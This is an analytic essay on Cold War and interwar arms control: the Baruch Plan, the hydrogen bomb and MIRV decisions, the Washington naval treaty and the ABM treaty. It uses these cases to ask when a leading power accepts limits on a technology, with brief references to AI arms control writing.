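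Neither side changed its position in the six months after Baruch's speech, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In December the commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing his proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Both countries had continued their bomb programmes during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

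The American lead was smaller than most American officials knew. A military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the United States had about seven. Truman did not know the number either, and was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947.

### Could the Baruch Plan have worked?

Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that there might have been no Cold War if Acheson's plan had succeeded, and blames its failure on the growing hostility between the former allies. On this account, the plan came close enough that better diplomacy or an earlier start might have saved it.

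The Soviet evidence makes that hard to believe. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examines cables from late 1946 between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November Stalin agreed to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal. This apparent concession came just after a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Holloway thinks Stalin mainly wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and that a reasonable-sounding alternative helped him do so. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

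American officials were not very willing either. Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, holds both sides responsible: Stalin would not accept limits, Truman and Baruch would not compromise, and many officials in Washington wanted to keep the monopoly. News of Soviet atomic spying in early 1946 made agreement harder. Not Even Past's review of a book by the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko says the spying made cooperation with Stalin political suicide for Truman. Another review of the book, Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, concludes from it that the obstacles would have been insurmountable anyway.

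Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. They think success would have needed a very different world, perhaps one in which Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equally strong. They are probably right. The United States never offered to stop making bombs during the talks, so nobody can be sure how Stalin would have responded. But his own bomb programme suggests that he would have accepted the pause and kept building.

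### The hydrogen bomb

The 1946 consultants had written that nobody knew how to reproduce on Earth the fusion reactions that power the Sun, and that people might never learn. By autumn 1949 the United States was deciding whether to try to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an ordinary atomic bomb to start fusion and has no obvious limit on its power. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb that August, Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged a crash programme to stay ahead.

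The commission referred the question to its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer. The committee met at the end of October. All its members hoped the world could avoid the weapon, but they disagreed about how. The majority wanted the United States to renounce it outright. In a separate annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the bomb. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because existing instruments would very probably detect a test.

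McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, took up their idea in The New York Review of Books in 1982. In his view it was, in effect, a ban on thermonuclear test explosions, and it needed little inspection because no country could be confident that a hydrogen bomb would work without testing it, or test one in secret. American instruments outside Soviet territory had detected the first Soviet atomic test within weeks, and a hydrogen bomb would be far more powerful. Each country could continue its theoretical work under the ban, so neither would have to start from nothing if the other broke it.

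Truman never heard the option of a mutual ban on the hydrogen bomb. He appointed Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, to advise him, but their staff did not study one. Acheson could not see why American restraint would persuade Stalin to hold back, and Oppenheimer never gave him a good reason. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb. On 31 January 1950 the three advisers met Truman for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it, they said they could, and he decided to go ahead.

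At that point neither country was ahead in hydrogen bombs, because neither knew how to make one. The United States had a large lead in ordinary atomic bombs, but the Soviet test had shaken American confidence and Truman was afraid of falling behind. But by 1952, physicists at Los Alamos had found a workable design, in which a first explosion compresses and ignites a separate second stage, and the United States was preparing to test it.

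A State Department panel on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer with Bundy as secretary, recommended that year that the United States postpone the test and explore a mutual standstill. Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of American military research and a member of the panel, had already made the case to Acheson. He believed the first real test would end the last chance of stopping the weapon. Acheson would not try to change a programme with so much technical and political momentum, and a committee of the National Security Council rejected a delay in October. According to Bundy, nobody ever put the idea to Truman.

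The United States exploded its thermonuclear device in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. The device was as big as a small building and had a yield of about ten megatons, some 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Accounts of when the Soviet Union caught up differ because they count different bombs. Bundy says that it tested a thermonuclear weapon within a year. That bomb, tested in August 1953, used some fusion but had only one stage and a yield of about 0.4 megatons. Zaidi and Dafoe count from November 1955, when the Soviet Union dropped a two-stage bomb from an aircraft.

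### Did the United States miss an opportunity?

The historian Barton Bernstein argued in 1989 that the US government may have missed a chance to stop the hydrogen bomb when it rejected a proposal to delay the first test in 1952. McGeorge Bundy had made a similar argument about 1949. Both arguments depend on whether the United States could safely have offered an agreement and whether Stalin would have accepted it.

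The United States probably could have made the offer safely. Strauss later claimed that a delay would have left the country at the mercy of the Soviet Union. But Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States could have done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still had time to catch up. Its much larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. Those bombs were also becoming very powerful. Two weeks after its first hydrogen test, the United States exploded a pure fission bomb of half a megaton.

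The rule would have needed more careful drafting than Bundy implies. Both countries were learning to use a little fusion to strengthen ordinary atomic bombs, and the Soviet device of 1953 was somewhere between an atomic bomb and a hydrogen bomb. The negotiators would have had to decide how much fusion would break the ban, or else limit the size of any explosion. A size limit would have been simpler, and distant instruments could have checked it roughly.

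Stalin's consent is much more doubtful. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. This is strong evidence against the majority's proposal of 1949, under which the United States would have stopped alone. It is weaker evidence against a mutual test ban, since the United States could have resumed work as soon as it detected a Soviet test. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the American test. Postponing the test by even six months would have let Washington make the offer to his successors, who were looking for ways to reduce tension.

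So the United States probably missed a low-risk opportunity to ask, though a lasting agreement was unlikely. Bundy claims no more than that. He puts much of the blame on secrecy, which confined the argument to a few people and left no time to develop a third option. Galison and Bernstein (1989) show that those people were arguing about much else, including whether the bomb would work, whether it would take resources from the atomic arsenal, and whether building it was moral.

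The Baruch Plan of 1946 was also partly to blame. Washington had insisted for three years that arms control required international ownership and thorough inspection, which made it awkward to propose a ban that needed neither, even though the ban was more practical. In the autumn of 1949, Oppenheimer warned the diplomat George Kennan that the government would not quickly agree to any arms-control plan less strict than the Baruch Plan.

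### Missiles with several warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and sends each to a different target. The United States first tested such missiles in August 1968. American planners wanted to be sure of getting past the missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow, and extra warheads were a cheap way to do it. When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, the Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV.

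As with the hydrogen bomb, the time to agree was before the tests were finished. No military would rely on MIRVs without flight tests, and radar could detect the warheads separating. Once the missiles were in their silos, satellites could count the silos but not the warheads on each missile. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted to seek a ban on MIRVs. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge President Richard Nixon to propose a mutual freeze on deploying strategic weapons.

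Both governments proposed a ban on MIRVs that spring, each on terms that suited only itself. The United States offered to ban testing and deployment but not production, and demanded on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union had always refused. Even without the inspection demand, the offer would have favored the United States. American engineers had almost finished their tests, so the United States could have produced and stored usable MIRVs, while the Soviet Union could not have begun testing its own.

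The Soviet delegation offered to ban the production and deployment of MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can each be aimed at a separate target) but to allow testing. This would have stopped the American missiles just before they entered service and given Soviet engineers time to catch up. The United States also had no good way to check a ban on production, since a factory can assemble warheads indoors. Neither government is likely to have expected the other to accept its proposal. The first American missiles with MIRVs entered service in June 1970.

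Washington had several reasons to protect its lead. The Soviet Union was building new missiles quickly while the United States was not, and MIRVs let the Americans add warheads without adding missiles. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes a political reason that dated back to Kennedy's presidency. American presidents wanted agreements with Moscow, but they also had to convince West Germany and other allies that the United States would still defend them. New weapons helped reassure the allies and persuaded sceptics at home that the treaties were safe. Defending the 1963 test ban, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told senators that it might even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at the underground testing that the treaty allowed.

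SALT produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences, which removed much of the original reason for MIRVs. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side but did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, which the Nixon administration could accept partly because American missiles would carry more warheads.

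That advantage soon began to disappear. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975. Its missiles were bigger than the American ones and could carry more. The largest, which NATO called the SS-18, eventually carried up to ten warheads, while the American Minuteman III carried three. By the late 1970s many American officials feared that part of the Soviet force could destroy most of their land-based missiles in a first strike. Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had gone "off the tracks" because negotiators argued over numbers of weapons and neglected such technical changes.

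In December 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had managed the talks as Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters that he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like. His regret doesn't show that a ban was possible. The Soviet Union might have refused even a fair offer, since any ban on testing would have left it without a technology that the Americans had already mastered. A fair offer would have had to come before August 1968, when neither side had run a test.

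### How long the American leads lasted

| Weapon | First American test | First comparable Soviet test | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| MIRVs | August 1968 | 1973 | about 5 years |

The American lead in usable hydrogen bombs was shorter than the table suggests. The device the United States tested in 1952 was too big for any aircraft, and it did not test one small enough for an aircraft to carry until March 1954, 20 months before the Soviet two-stage test.

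American officials sometimes predicted accurately how long a lead would last. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant advised that other countries could catch up on the atomic bomb within four years, which proved almost exactly right. But in a later war plan, officials assumed the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to succeed quickly. In 1950 Truman made the opposite mistake, or was at least being cautious, when he acted as if the Soviet Union might build the hydrogen bomb first.

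None of the three leads was a decisive advantage. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had an atomic bomb. The United States could probably have done great damage to Soviet cities in those years, but it could not make Stalin accept its terms, and few of its leaders wanted to start another war to try. A country that expects so little from its lead should be willing to give it up for modest concessions. But American officials valued each lead for what it might do in a crisis, and gave less weight to what would happen when the other side had the same weapon.

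The cases differ most in what an agreement would have required. The Baruch Plan would have required foreign officials to own mines and run factories inside the Soviet Union. A ban on hydrogen bomb tests or MIRV flight tests would have required only that both sides stop tests that each could observe from outside the other's territory. Those two bans would have been much easier to check, but the opportunity for them was short, because each would lose most of its value once one side had finished testing.

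*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison 2023) argues that proposals to pause or abolish AI development repeat nuclear-era proposals that failed because they required leading states to give up sovereignty. It adds that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. The sovereignty explanation fits the Baruch Plan well, but it does not fit the hydrogen bomb or MIRVs, where a test ban would have taken away very little sovereignty. Washington never proposed a test ban for the hydrogen bomb, and by the time it proposed one for MIRVs it had nearly finished its own tests.

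## When did a leading power accept limits?

American governments would not give up their lead in atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs or MIRVs, but they accepted limits on two other kinds of weapon in which the United States could probably have outbuilt everyone else. In 1922 the United States agreed with Britain, Japan, France and Italy to limit battleships, and in 1972 it agreed with the Soviet Union to limit defences against nuclear missiles. Battleships were an old weapon by 1922, but the treaty stopped a new and much more powerful generation before most of the ships were finished.

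### The battleship race after the First World War

In 1916 Congress authorised ten battleships and six battle cruisers, which had similar guns but less armour and more speed. President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world" and kept building after the war, partly to push Britain into sharing leadership in the League of Nations. Japan planned eight ships of each type. Britain, long the strongest naval power, had stopped building such ships, hoping the United States would too. When it did not, David Lloyd George's government reluctantly decided in the winter of 1920–21 to compete, as Goldstein and Maurer recount in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994).

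Britain, Japan and the United States were each short of money or of public support for their naval race. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Japan's naval budget grew more than fivefold between 1915 and 1921, to almost a third of the national budget. Britain's economy shrank by nearly 10% in 1921, and newspapers that usually supported the navy demanded cuts. The United States could best afford the race, but its voters were tired of paying for weapons. Senator William Borah proposed a resolution asking the president to negotiate naval reductions with Britain and Japan, and Congress passed it by a huge majority.

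The new president, Warren Harding, had campaigned for a big navy. He wanted an offer that would please the public if the other powers accepted it and win back support for the building programme if they refused. He told a friendly journalist how the United States would respond to a refusal: "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the Senate's foreign relations committee and was a delegate to the conference, was sure that neither Britain nor Japan would accept.

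The General Board, the US Navy's senior advisers, wanted to keep building warships. It proposed ceilings of a million tons each for the American and British battle fleets and 600,000 for Japan's, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes rejected that advice and kept his own plan secret until the conference opened on 12 November 1921. He then called for all three countries to stop building at once, and read out what each should scrap.

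Hughes's plan, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), required more of the United States than of Britain or Japan. The United States would scrap 15 old ships and 15 unfinished ones, on which it had spent more than $330 million. Some of the unfinished ships were over 80% complete. Britain would cancel four ships it had not yet laid down and scrap 19 old ones. Japan would abandon 15 ships that it was building or planning and scrap ten old ones.

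### What the Washington treaty limited

The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. Its text, published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), classes both battleships and battle cruisers as "capital ships" and sets a ceiling on each navy's total tonnage.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
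| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore wider than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the parties could not start building one for ten years. They had to tell each other when they laid down a replacement and how big it was. They also agreed to hold a conference after eight years to consider whether new technology required changes to the treaty.

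Hughes had to compromise to get an agreement. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a powerful battleship it had nearly finished, so the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. The United States gave up 771,000 tons of warships, less than the 846,000 Hughes had offered, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012).

The ratio was harder to settle because Japanese planners wanted 70% of American strength and the Americans would allow only 60%. Japan accepted 60% once Britain and the United States promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines. Without strong bases there, an American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan in the first months of a war.

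### Counting battleships without inspectors

The treaty had no inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the treaty needed none, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty expected to hear about any new battleship before long. A navy could have cheated by making a ship slightly heavier than it declared, but it would have gained little.

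Armies and aircraft were much harder to check. A country with conscription could call up trained reservists quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Hughes left naval aircraft out of his plan because commercial aircraft were easy to adapt for military use. Inspectors could have watched the factories, as Allied inspectors did in defeated Germany, but governments feared that inspections would also expose their military weaknesses (the transparency–security trade-off). The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. American officials were worried that Japan would learn how weakly they had defended the Philippines.

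Coe and Vaynman persuasively explain why the powers could limit battleships but not aircraft. Their argument explains less about cruisers, the smaller and faster warships that protected trade. Outsiders could count cruisers nearly as well as battleships, and Hughes had proposed limits on cruisers and submarines. But France refused to accept limits on smaller ships after getting a low ratio for battleships, and Britain wanted more cruisers than anyone else to protect its empire.

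### The race moves to cruisers, and Japan leaves

The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number. The main navies soon began building large cruisers, and a conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on numbers. They reached an agreement with Japan in London in 1930, where the powers also agreed not to start any replacement battleships before 1937. France and Italy would not join the new limits on smaller ships. Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, had to overrule his naval staff to sign.

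By then many Japanese officers saw the ratio as a restraint on their country's rise. They had the stronger position in Tokyo after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Takahashi Korekiyo had welcomed the treaty as prime minister in 1922. He was still resisting higher military spending as finance minister when rebel soldiers murdered him in February 1936.

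Japan then built the *Yamato* and its sister ship, the most powerful battleships in the world, at nearly twice the old weight limit. It hid their guns and armour from foreign intelligence. Spies and newspapers could discover that a shipyard was building a battleship without learning how good the ship was.

### Did the United States give up a real lead at sea?

In 1921 the American lead was mostly in unfinished ships. The treaty at first left Britain with 580,450 tons of capital ships and the United States with 500,650. If the United States had finished the 15 ships that Hughes offered to scrap, it would have added 618,000 tons, for a total of about 1.1 million tons of modern ships. Britain would have had about 750,000 tons after building its four planned ships. To draw level, it would have needed to build 12 ships of that size instead of four, and the Admiralty expected the United States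 to stay ahead in an all-out race.

Some analysts think the United States would never have finished the warships. The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz, whom Goldstein and Maurer discuss, said the treaty may have been "irrelevant" because domestic politics would have stopped heavy spending anyway. The promise about Pacific bases supports his view. Hughes made it partly because he was sure Congress would not pay for those bases in peacetime.

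The naval historian John H. Maurer replies, in the same book, that Berkowitz relies too much on hindsight. British attempts to negotiate limits in 1919 had failed. In 1921 most officials expected any agreement to let the United States complete its programme while the others built to match. Congress had also asked for a mutual reduction rather than a unilateral halt. A British or Japanese refusal would have given Harding a much better case for funding the programme.

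Maurer's argument is the stronger one, at least on the ships. The United States gave up a lead it would probably have had by the mid-1920s, though perhaps with fewer ships than the navy wanted. In exchange it got equality with Britain at far lower cost. The other Washington agreements also replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, which American naval planners had feared. The United States kept its margin over Japan as well. By the early 1930s American battleships could still fire about 1.7 times the weight of shells that Japan's could, according to StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*.

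The limits became a disadvantage in the 1930s. Goldstein and Maurer write that the treaty system helped to slow British and American rearmament when Japan was preparing to leave it. Britain may have lost more than the United States. The historian Corelli Barnett called the conference a catastrophe for Britain and thought the country should have kept its alliance with Japan and built more ships.

### Why missile defence seemed dangerous

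By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Many American strategists thought this kept the peace, because neither side could gain by striking first. They worried that missile defences would upset the balance.

Suppose a country can shoot down 100 warheads. If its enemy attacks with 1,000, the defence stops only a tenth of them. But if the country strikes first and destroys most of the enemy's missiles, the enemy may have only 150 warheads left to fire back, and the same defence stops two-thirds of them. Both governments can work this out, so in a crisis each has more reason to fire first. The enemy also has a reason to build more missiles in peacetime, to make sure enough get through.

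When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972, only the Soviet Union had a working missile defense system, with 64 interceptors around Moscow. The United States had started building sites in North Dakota and Montana but had finished neither. American officials nevertheless thought their country was ahead in the technology because it was better at computers, electronics and precision manufacturing.

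### How the United States settled on two sites

President Lyndon Johnson proposed talks on missile defence in the mid-1960s, hoping to avoid an expensive race. Richard Nixon was keener on building defences. In March 1969 his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed a system called Safeguard with a dozen sites across the country. The secretary of state, William Rogers, and the chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, wanted to ban such systems.

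Congress made the larger plan impossible. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on money for the first two sites, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Laird and his deputy, David Packard, then changed their position. If Congress would pay for only two sites, they wanted a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to two as well. In April 1970 the United States proposed very low limits, and the Soviet Union immediately accepted them in principle.

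A few months later Congress seemed willing to pay for more sites if they protected missile silos, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the American delegation demanded four sites for every Soviet one, and later two for one. The Pentagon then suggested that the United States put thousands of small interceptors beside its silos while the Soviet Union kept only its Moscow site. Nixon and Henry Kissinger refused to pursue this because they were sure the Soviets would accept only equal terms.

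The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, one to protect its capital and one to protect a field of missile silos. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept its site in North Dakota.

A companion agreement froze offensive missiles for five years. The United States could keep about 1,050 launchers for long-range missiles on land, and the Soviet Union could keep 1,618. On submarines, the United States was allowed 656 launchers and the Soviet Union 740. Each side could raise its submarine limit by dismantling older launchers, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The freeze halted the Soviet build-up, and American officials expected to offset their lower numbers with about 3,200 warheads on MIRVed missiles by 1977, as Cameron reports.

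Coe and Vaynman argue that the 1972 freeze succeeded, when a similar American proposal had failed in 1964, because satellites had become good enough to check it. Missile defences were harder to check because the treaty allowed some testing, whereas under a complete ban any test would have been a violation. Negotiators had to define how powerful certain radars could be and how countries could test anti-aircraft missiles, so that nobody could turn those into a missile defence. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that American engineers could keep testing.

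### Three purposes in one treaty

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, John D. Maurer (not the naval historian John H. Maurer) uses the missile defence treaty to show that people can support the same limit for incompatible reasons. He distinguishes three purposes of arms control, each with its own explanation of why wars happen.

People who seek disarmament blame arms industries, armed forces and the attitudes they spread, and value even a small agreement as a step towards dismantling them. Those who seek stability blame weapons that reward a first strike, and want to ban such weapons permanently. Those who seek advantage blame aggressive governments. They want agreements that keep peaceful countries ahead, and are usually willing to drop an agreement once it stops doing so.

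Rogers and Smith wanted stability, while Laird and Packard wanted advantage. The treaty satisfied both pairs because they were thinking about different periods. Rogers and Smith got immediate limits with no expiry date. Laird and Packard got a pause in Soviet deployment, freedom to continue research, and a clause that let either country withdraw if the treaty endangered its "supreme interests". Kissinger wanted some of each, and in a memo of May 1969 he hoped for an agreement that preserved "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

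Disarmament mattered less to the officials who made the treaty. Supporters of disarmament took up the treaty mainly in the 1980s, when they argued that neither superpower would cut its missiles deeply if the other could build a large defence. The claim that the treaty served three purposes at once is therefore more accurate for its whole history than for the Nixon government's aims in 1972.

Cameron pays more attention to Nixon's political troubles. The Vietnam War had turned much of the public against military spending. By late 1970 the arms talks were stuck, pressure on North Vietnam had achieved little, and Nixon's approach to China had produced nothing yet. He needed a success before the 1972 election. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to combine a treaty on missile defence, Moscow's main concern, with some limits on offensive missiles.

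Like Kennedy, Nixon had to reassure America's allies, though he himself doubted the promise to defend them. He said privately that no president "could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn". The freeze at least kept the missile balance from getting worse, and his administration went ahead with a new bomber, a new submarine missile and studies for a new land-based missile.

### How the missile defence treaty ended

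In the 1980s Ronald Reagan's administration wanted to develop missile defences that used new technologies, some of them in space. Its lawyers argued that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed tests of such systems, but many of the treaty's supporters disagreed. The technology was not ready, and the treaty survived both this dispute and the discovery of a large Soviet radar that violated it.

By the late 1990s, better interceptors and the fear of a small missile attack by a country such as North Korea had persuaded many American conservatives that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was no longer useful. Bill Clinton's administration asked Russia to amend it to allow a limited national missile defence, and Russia refused. George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

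John D. Maurer suggests that this was in some ways what the advantage-seekers of 1972 had intended, since the United States had held back the Soviet Union while American research continued, then left the treaty when it was ready to build. But the plan was less successful than that implies. Laird and Packard had wanted an advantage over Moscow, and the defences Bush built were designed to stop a few missiles and were far too small to stop a Russian attack.

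### Was the American lead in missile defence worth much?

Soviet behaviour is the best evidence that American missile defence was valuable. Moscow wanted limits on it more than anything else in the SALT talks, and rejected every version that would have given the United States more sites. The US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, are also unlikely to have fought so hard to reopen the terms if they had thought the technology worthless.

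In 1972 the United States could not turn its missile-defence technology into a large working system. The Senate had approved even the first two sites of the Safeguard system only on a tied vote, and critics doubted that it would work at all. The United States finished its North Dakota site in 1975 and shut it down within a few months, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed it to keep running. Reagan's much more ambitious programme produced nothing ready to deploy in the 1980s.

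The United States gave up less in 1972 than it had in 1922. In 1922 it scrapped battleships after paying for much of their steel, and it could have finished many of them within a few years. In 1972 it gave up the chance to build missile defences that Congress might not have funded and that might not have worked, and it got a ceiling on Soviet missiles in return. Laird and Packard would have disputed this, since they believed Congress would eventually pay for four sites.

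## What makes a leading power willing to be bound?

The United States accepted limits on battleships, orbital weapons and missile defences, but not on atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs or MIRVs. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), explain such differences by whether governments want a limit (its desirability) and whether the limit could work (its feasibility).

How much states want to control a weapon depends on its military value compared with its "horribleness", which includes cruelty, indiscriminate killing and the danger of upsetting a military or political balance. Most governments have renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers keep nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because they are so useful. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control usually succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable militarily.

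Whether an agreement is feasible depends on how clear the rule is, whether governments can obey it, whether others can check, and how many countries have to take part. Obeying can be surprisingly hard. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's cities, until German crews flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the mutual restraint collapsed.

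Lamberth and Scharre say less about which country is ahead than about the weapon itself, but a leading power has to consider both. In 1970, a ban on MIRVs would have required the United States to give up a weapon it had nearly finished, and the Soviet Union to give up one it had not begun to test.

### The weapon, the lead and the ranking

A leading power gives up least when the weapon has little military value, as with bombs in orbit. Missile defence is a harder case because Moscow took it much more seriously than the technology's American critics did.

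Governments are more willing to accept limits on a weapon they know has little value than on one whose value is unclear. Lamberth and Scharre note that governments unsure what a new weapon can do may prefer to keep the option open. Before the First World War, European powers banned shells that spread poison gas, without knowing how useful gas would be. Germany, looking for a weapon that would win the war, then released chlorine at Ypres from canisters, which the ban did not cover. But armed forces find it easier to give up a weapon they do not yet rely on, which probably helped the early bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons on the seabed.

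A leader may also accept a limit because it expects its lead to shrink. Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, argues that secrecy makes this rare. Countries hide their research to keep rivals from copying it, so the leader cannot see how close its rivals are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in service, and the leader is stuck in a race it cannot win. Early limits therefore appeal only to unusually far-sighted governments that suspect their lead will be short. Canfil supports this with two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and with data on early agreements since 1850.

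Vannevar Bush foresaw that the American lead in atomic weapons would shrink, but he was only an adviser. When it did shrink, Truman tried to restore it with the hydrogen bomb instead of seeking a limit. A shrinking lead seems to make a leading power more willing to accept a limit only if that power doubts that more effort would restore the lead. Melvin Laird and David Packard had that doubt about missile defence in 1970, when Congress was reluctant to pay for it.

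A leading power will also more readily sign a limit that freezes the existing ranking than one that reverses it. The Washington treaty of 1922 kept the American navy level with Britain's and ahead of Japan's, while the Baruch Plan would eventually have ended the American atomic monopoly. But the follower will want something in return for accepting a frozen ranking. Japan got the promise about Pacific bases, whereas the American offer on MIRVs gave the Soviet Union nothing comparable. The missile defence treaty partly avoided this problem because each side could consider itself ahead, the Soviet Union in working defences and the United States in technology.

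### Visibility, cost and shared fear

A country that can check compliance from outside does not have to trust its rival or admit inspectors, and it can respond in kind to violations. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too. They think fear of such retaliation restrains governments more than a treaty's legal status does.

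But being able to check a limit matters little if a government does not want the limit. Proposed bans on hydrogen bomb tests and MIRV flight tests would have been much easier to check than the Baruch Plan, and they failed too.

The cost of an arms race can make a government want a limit, as it did with battleships and missile defence. But saving money was a reason to build MIRVs, because they added warheads without adding missiles.

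Fear of a shared disaster may matter more than money. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, describes a trade-off between the benefits of reaching any agreement and each side's wish for the best possible terms. Governments give more weight to the benefits when they can imagine what failure would bring. In the Cold War, it took the Cuban missile crisis to make them imagine it clearly. Weisiger thinks that the longer countries keep nuclear weapons without using them, the harder it will be to revive that fear.

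Weisiger doubts that near-disasters made governments much more open to arms control. In 1983, for example, Soviet officials misread a NATO exercise called Able Archer as a sign of a possible attack. When a government is eager for an agreement, the other side may demand political concessions in return for signing, as the Soviet Union did over orbital weapons in October 1962.

The nuclear cases are also limited evidence about this kind of fear. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) point out that the main nuclear danger came from using the weapons, not from developing them. Some Manhattan Project scientists wondered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but their informal calculations suggested this was extremely unlikely, and the more formal study came after the first tests. So no president had to decide whether to give up a decisive advantage because building the weapon might destroy everyone.

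### The veil of uncertainty

The idea that rivals should agree on rules before they know who will win has the most developed theory behind it. It resembles a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. RAND's *Outer Space and the Veil of Ignorance* (2022) applies Rawls's idea to space law. Nobody yet knows who will profit from space mining or who will pay to clear debris, so this is a good time to agree on rules.

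Real governments know which country they represent. The political scientist Oran Young therefore used a weaker idea, the "veil of uncertainty", which he took from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. Negotiators behind this veil know who they are but cannot easily predict how a rule will affect their interests over time, as Young's *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) explains. Applied to an arms race, the argument has five premises:

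1. The rule will last a long time and be hard to change.
2. Neither side can tell whether it will be ahead or behind during that time.
3. Each side prefers a secure, moderate outcome to a gamble between winning and losing almost everything.
4. Each side will therefore accept terms it could live with in either position.
5. As the technology develops, the likely winner becomes apparent and has less reason to accept those terms.

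Young's *The politics of international regime formation* (1989) deals mainly with how uncertainty changes bargaining. When negotiators cannot work out who would gain most, they spend less time dividing fixed gains and more time looking for arrangements that help everyone. Young also thought agreement was more likely after a shock, and when there were simple terms, clear ways to check compliance and effective leaders. Six later studies of Arctic environmental and resource issues mostly supported these ideas. If all five conditions hold, rivals should agree early. But the Arctic findings may not apply to arms races, because a country can usually recover when others cheat on a pollution agreement and may not be able to after losing an arms race.

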